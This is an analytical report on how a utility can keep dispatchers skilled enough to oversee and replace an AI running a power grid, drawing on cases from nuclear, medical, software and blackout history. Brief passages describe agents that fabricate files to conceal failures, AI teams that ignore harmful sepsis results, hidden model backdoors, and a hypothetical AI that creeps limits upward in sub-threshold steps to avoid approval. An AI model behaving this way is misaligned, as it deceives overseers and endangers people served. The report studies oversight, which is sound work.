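Fogbank is a classified material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76. The government made it in the 1980s, then stopped production and dismantled the plant in the 1990s, apart from a pilot facility. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left.

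The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* recounts that engineers arrived at a tentative process for making Fogbank in March 2007, but the material had problems in final tests. The agency made the work a top priority that September. It later said it had been producing Fogbank successfully since spring 2008, while the Examiner dates the breakthrough to some months after that. The agency spent $69 million on the production problems, and the date for the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008.

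In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denies that it forgot the recipe but concedes that the departure of experienced staff made it harder to rebuild production. It credits the recovery to help from across the nuclear weapons complex and from commercial firms.

Poor management also played a part. GAO found that the agency had identified Fogbank as one of the programme's highest risks but failed to carry out its plan for managing that risk, and was late to develop a cheaper alternative. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that bad planning mattered at least as much as the lack of trained staff. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* goes further, arguing that the agency only had to give the work some emphasis. Both groups were answering people who used Fogbank to argue for new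 warheads or facilities, so each side had a reason to prefer its own explanation. Poor management probably delayed work that the loss of expertise had already made hard.

Better records might have helped. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that workers at the Rocky Flats Plant, which made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, documented every process in detail, and that today's staff use those records to make decisions. Even a full log of an AI's switching orders would do little to help new dispatchers unless it also showed why the orders were right.

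The Astute and Fogbank recoveries both show that a field can regain expertise after losing most of it. But the people rebuilding it had years, which a blackout would not allow, and could call on others with relevant skills. Schank, Riposo and colleagues (2005), in *The United Kingdom’s Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1*, recommended that Britain keep a core of designers through lean periods and move towards working with other countries.

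## Can skilled reviewers, other AI systems or formal proofs catch the errors?

Skilled reviewers, other AI systems and formal proofs each catch some errors, but none covers everything that can go wrong in a control room. Skilled reviewers miss errors when they have too much to review or when the AI is usually right. AI reviewers are fast and find real faults, but different AI reviewers tend to notice the same things. A formal proof can rule out an error completely if someone has first described the error correctly. Keeping dispatchers skilled is expensive, so a utility needs to know which dispatcher skills these methods could replace.

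### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or its silence, without enough independent checking. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) distinguishes two errors that result. In an error of omission, a dispatcher overlooks an overloaded line because the AI raised no alarm. In an error of commission, the dispatcher carries out a bad order despite having evidence against it. In simulator studies that Stein describes, pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, after saying beforehand that they wouldn't.

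The clearest measurements of whether skilled reviewers catch AI errors come from medicine. In a randomised study of clinicians in 13 US states, an accurate AI model raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. When clinicians also saw explanations of the biased model's advice, their accuracy was still 9.1 points below baseline, and the small improvement could be due to chance. In other studies that Stein reviews, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6 to 11 percent of cases. Experts were generally less vulnerable than novices, but they still made these errors.

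Even with the smaller benefit, AI would raise clinicians' average accuracy as long as the model was biased less than about a fifth of the time (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) ≈ 0.20), so these results don't mean that clinicians should work without it. The results are worrying because the clinicians' own knowledge protected them so poorly when the model was wrong.

A more reliable AI can make the remaining errors harder to catch, because people learn that checking is usually a waste of time. Nuclear regulators have months for a review, which removes the pressure to make snap judgements, but Stein expects habit to have a similar effect over the years. That is a forecast, since regulators have barely begun to use AI this way. Adding colleagues may not help much either. In one experiment, teams responded no better than individuals to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag. People who felt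 personally accountable made fewer errors of both types, but just following the procedure gave no such protection.

### Approval fatigue and volume

The clinicians in those studies judged one case at a time. Someone supervising an AI agent has to follow its reasoning, plans, tool use and messages, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, the same person is usually also using the agent to do their own work. People tire of approving the agent's actions and start taking shortcuts. Experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

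Both shortcuts work most of the time. But agents can produce reports that conceal a failure, for example by fabricating a file or replacing a source they couldn't access with one they could. A dispatcher who read only the AI's summary of its switching orders would miss such a failure, even if they knew the network well.

Mitchell and colleagues also worry about developers training agents on these approvals. Tired reviewers tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training could reward such summaries and make the next version harder to oversee. Their position paper doesn't measure how many errors tired reviewers let through.

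*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. Output per developer roughly doubled within ten months. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

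| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. By a rough calculation, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11). The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment as before.

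Despite all this, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it supports the idea that a company can hand much of its review to machines.

He and colleagues warn, however, that reversals are a crude measure that misses many defects and incidents, as well as hard-to-maintain code. A steady share of a growing total also means more reversals, which rose about 1.4-fold per developer while pull requests rose 1.8-fold. On a power network, the number of bad orders matters, and nobody can reverse one that has burnt out a transformer. The finding applies best to work with good tests and easy ways to undo mistakes, such as the Bun port.

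### The case for letting AI check AI

If AI can check AI, a utility needs fewer human experts. A second AI could examine all 300 orders in a shift, while the dispatchers in the earlier example checked one in ten. It would work as well at night as during the day. The utility could test it on thousands of past faults and install an improved version overnight, whereas a new dispatcher needs years of training. In science, *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) predicts that AI will eventually both write papers and review them, because it produces text faster than people can read it.

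AI reviewers already find things that people miss. Two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, tried a Google review tool in 2026. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that 92.1 percent of participants found the feedback helpful, and that 35.4 percent of theory-paper authors found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. At a third conference, AAAI, most participating authors preferred the AI reviews to the human ones. Authors may like a review for reasons other than its accuracy, but *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested accuracy by having 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from the Nature journals. It found that 81.8 percent of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct.

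Mitchell and colleagues dispute the related view that better alignment will make human oversight obsolete. They reply that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that regulations still require oversight. Neither reply is very strong, because AI is improving quickly and a legal duty to employ a reviewer doesn't make the reviewer useful. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that some failures are unavoidable in systems flexible enough to serve people whose needs conflict. That argument is probably stronger, because a more capable checker would not remove the conflict.

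Whether the utility can do without experts therefore depends on how much a person must know to use an AI checker, and on whether the checker makes the same mistakes as the AI it checks.

### What the human judge has to know

In AI-assisted review, one AI proposes an order, another looks for faults in it, and a person decides. Suppose the reviewing AI warns that closing a breaker will overload a transformer if the wind drops. The dispatcher doesn't have to discover that risk unaided, but still has to understand the warning, judge whether the wind is likely to drop tonight, and decide whether leaving the breaker open would be worse. If the reviewing AI misses a fault, the dispatcher will make an error of omission unless something else prompts them to look for it.

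AI safety researchers have proposed debate to help people judge answers to questions that are too hard for them to answer alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and each attacks the weakest step in the other's case. The disagreement should then narrow to a single claim that the human judge can check.

In the control room, one AI might argue for closing a breaker because the transformer has 10 megawatts to spare. The other replies that the figure comes from a 40-minute-old sensor reading. A judge who could never have drawn up the switching plan can still check the time on the reading and, if it is old, ask a crew to measure the load.

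The judge has to know that readings go stale and that 40 minutes is too long during the evening peak. Without that knowledge, the judge may side with whichever AI sounds more convincing. Debate also fails if neither system notices the real problem, or if the argument depends on something the judge can't check in time. A dispatcher with five minutes to detect an overload may not have time for a second round of debate.

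Poor AI advice can also make a judge worse. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) cites a 2024 study by DeVerna and colleagues in which imperfect AI fact-checks reduced people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. In a four-week study by Rani and colleagues (2026), people judged claims more accurately with an AI's help, but their accuracy before receiving that help didn't detectably improve. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the AI held them back. Still, a utility shouldn't assume that dispatchers will learn the job by judging AI arguments about it.

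### When the checkers share a weakness

In the reviews of Nature papers, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for two human reviewers and 5.1 percent for a human and an AI reviewer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* concludes that AI should add to a human panel instead of replacing it. The study counted shared criticisms, not shared mistakes, and accurate reviewers will sometimes agree because they are both right. Even so, a third AI reviewer probably adds less than a third person would.

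The cost of shared mistakes is easy to calculate. Suppose each of two checkers misses a share *m* of errors, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical):

share that both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

If two AIs each miss 10 percent of errors and their misses are independent, 1 percent of errors get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 5.5 percent get past. A human dispatcher who misses half of all errors would do slightly better than that second AI if the dispatcher's misses were independent of the first AI's, because only 5 percent would get past both (0.1 × 0.5). A mediocre human checker can therefore be as useful as an excellent AI that shares the first AI's blind spots. The advantage shrinks if the dispatcher learned the job from the first AI or reads its verdict before forming an opinion.

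Checkers from different developers might be less likely to miss the same errors. To find out, the utility's experts would have to plant errors and count how many both systems miss.

AI reviewers may also have something like automation bias. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers that were apparently AI models checked drafts by a writer that made errors 30 percent of the time. When told the true rate, the reviewers looked something up in all 40 reviews. When told the rate was 3 percent, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 percent of briefs. Across the experiment, the reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it.

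*Counting the Bandages* also gives a rule for when to stop reviewing. If skipping review is acceptable below an error rate of *q*, the organisation should first complete about 3/*q* audits in a row without finding an error. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance of *n* such audits in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is about 5 percent when *n* is 3/*q*.

Suppose the utility can tolerate one bad order in 10,000. To show that it can manage without expert review, it would need about 30,000 clean audits, which would take experts 5,000 hours at ten minutes each. The result would cover only the kind of order audited, so 30,000 orders from quiet afternoons would not show that the AI is reliable in an ice storm. The utility might also have to start again after a major update to the AI.

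### Teams of AI agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several AI agents working together behave as safely as one. Anthropic's Claude models built software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. The software was meant to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

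Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose which one to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the other 73 cost only $500 each, the average would be $1,445 per patient.

Teams of agents sacrificed far more safety than single agents with three of the five models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, teams caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, when the task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation. Tests on a single agent, or on a different task, poorly predicted how a team would behave.

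The agents in teams were less likely to run the finished sepsis software on real data, so they discovered fewer harmful results. When they did discover one, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Differences in testing, discovery and attempted fixes accounted for 84 percent of the average gap on the sepsis task and a smaller share on the news task. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

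Naming a safety lead worked better. The manager made one coding agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed it to change any file. This helped with most models, but unevenly. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification. It brought teams back to about the single-agent level on the sepsis task, and did the same on the news task for every model but one.

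That result partly supports the case for AI checkers, because the safety lead was an AI. A utility might get better checking from its AI agents by making one of them responsible for it. But Srinivasan and colleagues supplied the safety goal and decided what counted as a safe result. They also used only Claude models, and every agent in a team ran on the same one. The agents were cooperating, whereas debaters are supposed to expose each other's errors, so the poor results of mutual review don't show how debate would perform.

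### What a proof checker confirms

Formal verification removes the need to trust a reviewer's judgement of each step. A person or an AI writes a claim and its proof in a precise language, and a program checks that every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. Lean is the best-known such program in mathematics. People can rely on a proof that Lean has checked even if they can't follow the argument.

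This happened in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which one must decide whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a long list of conditions. It held that for some fixed number *c* above zero, every method of solving the puzzle needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main term for OpenAI's faster method. The exponent grows in proportion to:

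*n* × log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*)

The part after *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually drops below *cn* for any *c*, and the hypothesis is false.

Lance Fortnow, who writes a blog with Bill Gasarch, accepted the result of Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) within two days, without verifying the proof. According to the paper's page, the text is mainly AI-generated and humans understand "some parts" of it. People soon began to catch up, and by 28 October the researchers Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof.

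People, too, can check a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), on the same blog, Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student checking every step of a difficult proof. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he couldn't give any. He understood the result only years later, through a different proof. A dispatcher could be in the same position with a switching plan that a computer had proved safe. If a line failed halfway through, the dispatcher wouldn't know how to change the plan.

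A proof checker can have faults. The security firm Trail of Bits found a bug in Lean, since patched, that made a bogus short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appear valid (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). A more common risk is that the checked claim differs from the one people have in mind. For instance, OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound on the running time of its 3-SAT method than its paper does, though it still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic relied on AI models to compare its Lean proof with the printed version, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

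Reading the claim is much less work than reading the proof. For one set of machine-checked results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that a reader has twelve statements to check instead of 249 pages. Sometimes a program can check the statement too. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Anthropic then used a separate program to confirm that the theorem's statement matched the one in Lean's standard mathematical library, but no such library contains an agreed statement of what a power network should do.

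### The specification problem

Engineers have used tools like Lean to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems, as Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* points out. They can specify much of this software exactly. A compiler, for example, must turn a program into machine code that does the same thing.

For the control room, engineers might start with the rule that no order may push a line above its rated current. They could then write a small program to block any order that breaks the rule, and prove that the program works. Proving this would be easier than proving anything general about the AI, and well worth doing.

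But the proof would apply to a mathematical description of the network and to the numbers that sensors report. Suppose a line can safely carry 450 amps and its sensor reads 20 percent low. When the line is carrying 500 amps, the sensor reports 400, and the verified program detects no overload. The program can also miss an overload if a repair crew reroutes a line and nobody updates the description. Somebody has to know which readings to doubt and send a person to check the equipment.

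The rule also leaves out most of what people want from a power network. An AI could obey it by disconnecting every customer, since a line with no current is never overloaded. Engineers can add a rule that customers must stay connected, but sometimes there isn't enough power for everyone. They then have to specify who loses power first, which requires knowing details such as which clinics and nursing homes have backup generators.

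Hospitals have the same difficulty, because a computer can prove that the two goals in the sepsis task conflict but not how much a hospital should spend to catch one more case. AI can help by drafting specifications and searching for situations in which a rule permits a disaster. Experienced people then have to recognise which of these situations are disasters and notice if an important one is missing.

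### The skills that remain

| Method | Work it can take over | What people must still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted review | Searching every order for faults | Judge whether a reported fault is real, and check some orders with no reported fault |
| Debate | Working through the whole plan | Settle the disputed fact, and notice if both sides have missed the real problem |
| AI team with a safety lead | Much of the testing of the finished system | Set the safety goal, and choose between goals that conflict |
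| Formal verification | Checking each step of a proof | Write the specification, keep the description of the network accurate, and test the sensors |

With good AI checkers, a utility could probably put fewer people on routine error detection and rely on a smaller group with deeper knowledge. It would have to find those people enough practice, because the checkers would handle the easier cases that dispatchers used to learn from.

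These methods help much less with the last of the four oversight tasks, which is operating or restoring the service without the AI. The hypothetical control room still needs eight able dispatchers to get through a 72-hour outage, even if its AI checkers catch every bad order.

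## What happens when the AI system stops and people must take over?

When an AI system stops, people have to notice, stabilise the service, run it by hand and eventually restore normal operation. Whether they succeed depends heavily on how much time they have. Many chemical units can stay safely shut down while engineers work out what to do, but a pilot may have only minutes. Success also depends on which tools still work and whether anyone on duty has practised taking over.

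In the real cases below, people lost autopilots, ordinary control software or office computers, none of which was modern AI. These systems made far fewer decisions than an AI dispatcher would.

### Why the AI might stop

The cause of the stop affects how much warning people get, how long they must work without the AI and what else they lose. A failed software update gives no warning, but the vendor may fix it within an hour. A cyberattack also comes without warning, and it can disable the screens and telephones that people would need to take over the AI's work.

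A vendor that drops a product will probably give notice, but the AI may never come back. The hypothetical control room's plan covers 72 hours without its AI, which is of little use if finding a replacement takes a year. A regulator or court could also order a model out of service because of a flaw found elsewhere. Every utility using that model would then need manual dispatchers on the same day, so none could lend staff to its neighbours.

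A deliberate shutdown is the easiest kind of stoppage to handle if the staff can schedule it for a quiet time, such as a mild Sunday in spring. If they switch the AI off because they distrust it, they also have to check what it did in the preceding hours.

### From recognition to restart

First, somebody has to notice that the AI has stopped. If an AI dispatcher crashes, its last figures might stay on the screen, and on a calm night these could look much like a steady network. A human dispatcher who knows how load normally drifts would become suspicious within minutes, but one who doesn't may not realise until an alarm sounds or the vendor calls.

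To stabilise the network, the staff then need to know which lines are close to their limits and which of the AI's orders are half finished, since a repair crew may be working on a line that the AI was about to make live. An experienced dispatcher can halt all unnecessary switching and disconnect a few customers to free up capacity. Staff without that experience have to work out the state of the network from diagrams while demand keeps changing.

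Running a power network by hand for days requires skills that include forecasting demand, scheduling generators and planning repairs. The closest evidence comes from FERC and NERC, who asked eight American utilities how they would restart a blacked-out network without their control computers. All eight said they could do it by sending staff to substations to read the instruments and work the switches. They expected this to take longer, especially in the later stages, which need more coordination. They would also lose the software that estimates the state of the whole network and checks what would happen if another line failed.

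That is encouraging, but the investigators had picked utilities they viewed as competent, and they relied on documents and discussions instead of watching anyone do it. These utilities also had staff who made operating decisions every day. If an AI had been making those decisions for ten years, the staff would lose the decision-maker as well as the screens.

Finally, somebody has to decide when to put the AI back in control. A cautious utility would first let the AI propose orders for a while and compare them with what its dispatchers would do. If the dispatchers can't produce good orders, they will learn very little from the comparison. They may then restore a faulty AI too early, as the shift leader did, or struggle for days without a sound one.

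### The attack on Ukrainian electricity distributors

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information, describe the attack in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). The attackers used the companies' own control software to open breakers at 27 or more substations, and locked the operators out of their workstations. They also wiped computers and corrupted the devices that carry commands to the substations, so even an operator who recovered a workstation could no longer close those breakers remotely.

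The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within hours. The attack had hit local distribution, so staff were reconnecting substations to a national grid that was still running. They could also still work the equipment on site. Until they lost the remote controls that afternoon, people had been deciding which breakers to open and close, so they presumably still knew how the network fitted together, though the investigators didn't measure anyone's skill.

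CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an account based on interviews with staff, reports that all three companies had restored power but were still running under constraints two months after the attack. CISA advises operators to plan for a control system that is working against safe operation. Switching off a compromised AI may therefore not be enough, because control room staff would also have to check any relay settings, network diagrams and maintenance records it could have altered.

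### Norsk Hydro and Air France 447

In March 2019, ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays) hit the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro. The company disconnected its computers worldwide and switched to manual work, with staff running jobs from printed orders. The smelters kept running, but several plants that press aluminium into shapes had to stop or cut output. At some sites, retired employees returned to help with the older methods. The attack cost the company tens of millions of dollars.

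Norsk Hydro's furnaces and presses still worked, and most of its customers could wait. It also had former employees who remembered how to work without the computers, but a company can count on such people for only a limited number of years after it automates.

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

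The engines and flight controls were working, and valid speed readings returned within about a minute. The French accident investigators found that the crew never identified the stall, even though a warning sounded. The copilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The captain returned from his rest within two minutes, but none of the three pilots worked out what was wrong in time.

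Other crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and landed safely, so this accident can't show how often pilots fail to take over. But it shows that a qualified crew with a working aircraft can still fail if nobody diagnoses the problem. At Norsk Hydro, people could make a mistake, notice it and try something else the next day.

### Restarting a dead grid

Power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and controls normally draw power from the grid. After a total blackout, only stations with their own source of starting power can begin the recovery, a process engineers call a black start. Hydropower turbines make up about 40 percent of the US units kept ready for black starts, although hydropower is only about 10 percent of US generating capacity (Gracia, O'Connor and colleagues, 2019, *Hydropower Plants as Black Start Resources*). They need stored water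 and little power to start, whereas a nuclear station usually takes days to restart.

A black start goes roughly as follows:

1. Staff establish what is damaged and which parts of the grid are dead.
2. A small source, such as a diesel generator, powers the first station's controls and safety equipment.
3. Staff start the turbine and bring the station up to speed.
4. Dispatchers make a route of lines live to carry power to a larger station, so that it can start too.
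5. They connect customers in small blocks, which creates an "island" of working grid around the stations.
6. They match the islands to each other electrically and join them.

Dispatchers rarely face the difficulties of steps 4 to 6 during normal operation. When they connect a district that uses 5 megawatts to a network supplying 25,000, demand rises by 0.02 percent and the generators absorb the increase. In an island supplying 100 megawatts, the same district adds 5 percent, and the frequency drops until the generators catch up. If it drops too far, protective equipment disconnects the generators and the island goes dark again.

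The district may also draw more than its usual 5 megawatts, because after hours without power its refrigerators, heaters and pumps all start at once. Gracia and colleagues note that a starting motor draws about ten times its normal power, so a dispatcher who relied on the usual figure could overload the island. Dispatchers can also face the unfamiliar problem of voltage that is too high. IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2020) explains that lines with no customers attached can cause this, so dispatchers have to compensate with coils or generators.

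Choosing the order of reconnection is also unlike dispatchers' everyday work. Some sites, such as nuclear stations, get power early for safety. But in the first hours, dispatchers choose many customers because their size and location help keep the generators steady, so customers who need power more may have to wait.

A checklist can only partly guide operators who are restoring a power grid after a blackout. NYISO's *System Restoration Manual* (2023), which covers New York's grid, tells operators to restore a backbone of high-voltage lines first but lets them change the route to suit conditions. To do that well, they have to understand why the planned route was a good one. Few will have learned this from a real blackout, and no utility can black out a region for practice. WECC's *Black Start Studies using PSLF* (2014), from the body that oversees grid reliability in western North America,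 suggests that simulation may be the only practical way to test a restoration plan.

Delay makes it harder to restore power, because substations' instruments and controls run on batteries while the grid is down. Suppose 48 substations each need an hour of a crew's time, and the batteries last eight hours. Six qualified crews would finish just in time, but four would reach only 32, and the other 16 would lose battery power before a crew arrived.

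### The Iberian blackout

The blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows that restarting a grid can take a long time even with expert staff and plenty of help. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including poor voltage control and generators that disconnected as the voltage rose, but does not name AI as one of them.

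People had almost no chance to stop the collapse. In the official chronology, the first major loss of generation came at 12:32:57 and the whole system was down by 12:33:24. Spain had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but operators switched it by hand and couldn't connect the rest of it in time, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Experience may also have misled them slightly. Half an hour earlier, Spanish and French operators had used an established procedure to calm swings in the grid's power and frequency. The procedure worked, but it also made the high voltage worse, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

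The restart was different because people had hours to act. The grid times below come from a first chronology by ENTSO-E (2025), and the figures for Spanish demand come from *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025).

| Local time | Time since the collapse | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:44 | 11 minutes | First line from France is live |
| 13:04 | 31 minutes | Line from Morocco is live |
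| By about 13:30 | 1 hour | Several Spanish hydropower stations have begun black starts |
| 16:11 | 3 hours 38 minutes | First Portuguese black start succeeds |
| 17:26 | 4 hours 53 minutes | Second Portuguese black start succeeds |
| 18:36 | 6 hours | First line between Spain and Portugal is live |
| About 23:00 | 10½ hours | Spain meets about 51% of demand |
| 00:22 | 12 hours | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
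| About 04:00 | 15½ hours | Spain's transmission grid is complete |
| 07:00 | 18½ hours | Spain meets 99.95% of demand |

Within ten minutes of the collapse, Portugal had asked its two black-start stations to restart, according to PAC World, but both succeeded only after failed attempts. One of them, the gas-fired Tapada do Outeiro, is kept only as a reserve. In Spain, local restarts failed in Galicia, Cantabria, Andalusia and several other areas, and dispatchers had to bring in power from neighbouring zones. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the 472-page final report, lists three causes of delay. Black-start units were hard to start, and uncontrollable solar and wind generation destabilised the islands of restored grid. Voice links also failed at local distributors and power stations, although the control room's own threat model assumes that telephones work in a blackout.

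Modern Power Systems reports that observers consider the Spanish restoration a model by international standards, despite these setbacks. The dispatchers had a lot of help, as France supplied up to 2,000 megawatts and Morocco 900, and Spanish gas-fired stations raised their output from about 5,000 megawatts to 12,000. Eighteen hours is therefore closer to a good result than a typical one for a blackout of this size. A utility whose dispatchers had never run an isolated section of the grid would probably need longer, though nobody has measured how much longer.

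### Services that can stop and services that can't

A safe resting state is a condition in which a system can stay without anybody running it. Many chemical units have one, which the protection layer reaches by closing the valves and relieving the pressure. The staff still need skill to start the unit again, but they can wait for someone who has it.

Some industrial equipment cannot go without power for long. In an aluminium smelter, the molten metal starts to solidify if the power stays off for several hours, which can ruin the equipment. Nuclear reactors keep producing heat after they shut down, so they still need cooling. All four Spanish reactors running on the day of the blackout shut down safely, but Linnert and colleagues note that their cooling then depended on emergency generators.

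An aircraft can't stop safely until it lands. A hospital can postpone operations and send ambulances elsewhere, but it can't pause care for patients already in intensive care. A power grid is physically stable when it is shut down, but the outage endangers the people who depend on it. Shutting down chemical plants can also endanger people if enough of them stop at once. For example, a water utility could run short of chlorine even if every factory that makes it had shut down safely.

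How long a service can wait for people to take over determines where the skilled people have to be. An intensive care unit needs them on every shift. A chemical plant may be able to fly them in, unless the same event means every other plant needs them too.

### Could a backup AI take over instead?

The utility could keep a second AI on standby instead of having eight dispatchers keep up their skills. This is probably the better option for a short outage, because the standby could take over within seconds at any hour, which people could not. It could also rehearse thousands of simulated black starts, whereas a human dispatcher might get a few days of simulator training a year. Like most dispatchers, it would have little experience of real blackouts.

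Sharma and Pursiainen are more sceptical, arguing that an AI facing conditions unlike its training may fail to act, fall back on rigid routines or repeat earlier responses. They would keep people in charge of crises, although they concede that stress and too much information also impair human judgement. They discuss AI design in general and don't test current systems on a restart. A good standby AI might well outperform tired dispatchers at balancing an island. It would have more trouble with a dead telephone line or a diesel generator that won't start, because somebody has to go and look.

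A common-cause failure that stops both AIs at once is more serious. Two copies of one model share its flaws, and an order to withdraw the model would stop both. Models from different vendors may still run in the same data centre or read the same faulty sensors. An attacker who controls the utility's network could reach both. Sharma and Pursiainen also warn that a model with a hidden backdoor can appear normal until something triggers the backdoor.

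A standby AI can help much less if some causes stop both systems. In an invented example, a utility's first AI is unavailable 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and the standby fails to take over 1 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the utility has no AI for about one hour a year. If a fifth of the first AI's downtime has a cause that also stops the standby, the utility has no AI for about 18 hours a year.

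The utility can reduce the overlap by using a different model, supplier, data centre and power supply. It could also use conventional software whose rules engineers can inspect, which would run the network less efficiently but wouldn't share a learned model's flaws. Neither choice protects against an attack on the control network or a blackout that outlasts the computers' backup power.

A good standby also changes which emergencies reach the dispatchers. If it handles nine stops out of ten, the tenth is more likely to be caused by an attack or a blackout than by a failed update.

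## What happens when the AI system keeps running but is wrong?

If an AI system keeps running while it is wrong, the service may look normal and the harm can grow until somebody notices. Small mistakes can pile up in settings or code that nobody understands. Bad information can lead the system to give wrong advice that looks sensible. A fault in a shared model can affect many operators at once. Even when people suspect the system is wrong, they may have to keep using it because nothing else can do the work.

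### Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

A single accepted change can do great harm. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software incorrectly. Its computers sent more than four million orders into the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that the firm's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, and nobody had acted on them. Staff were able to intervene while the orders were going out, but they misdiagnosed the problem and removed the new code from seven servers where it was working properly. The fault was in old code on an eighth server, and removing the new code set off the same fault on the other seven.

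On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. By one estimate, this cost the British economy up to £2.3 billion. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but many of the crashed computers could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them one at a time.

Neither was an AI failure, but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* uses both cases to show that severe harm requires only access to a privileged part of a system and a failure of the ordinary controls. An AI dispatcher constantly has that kind of access. But both failures were obvious within minutes, so they are better evidence of how far the effects of one bad change can spread than of how long a less obvious one can go unnoticed.

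### Small errors that add up

Suppose the AI in the hypothetical control room also sets how much load each transformer may carry, and a person has to approve any change of more than 5 percent. Every three months the AI raises one transformer's limit by 1 percent, because the last increase caused no trouble. After five years the limit is 22 percent higher (1.01²⁰ ≈ 1.22), and nobody has approved any of the increases. The transformer works until the hottest evening in a decade, when it overheats.

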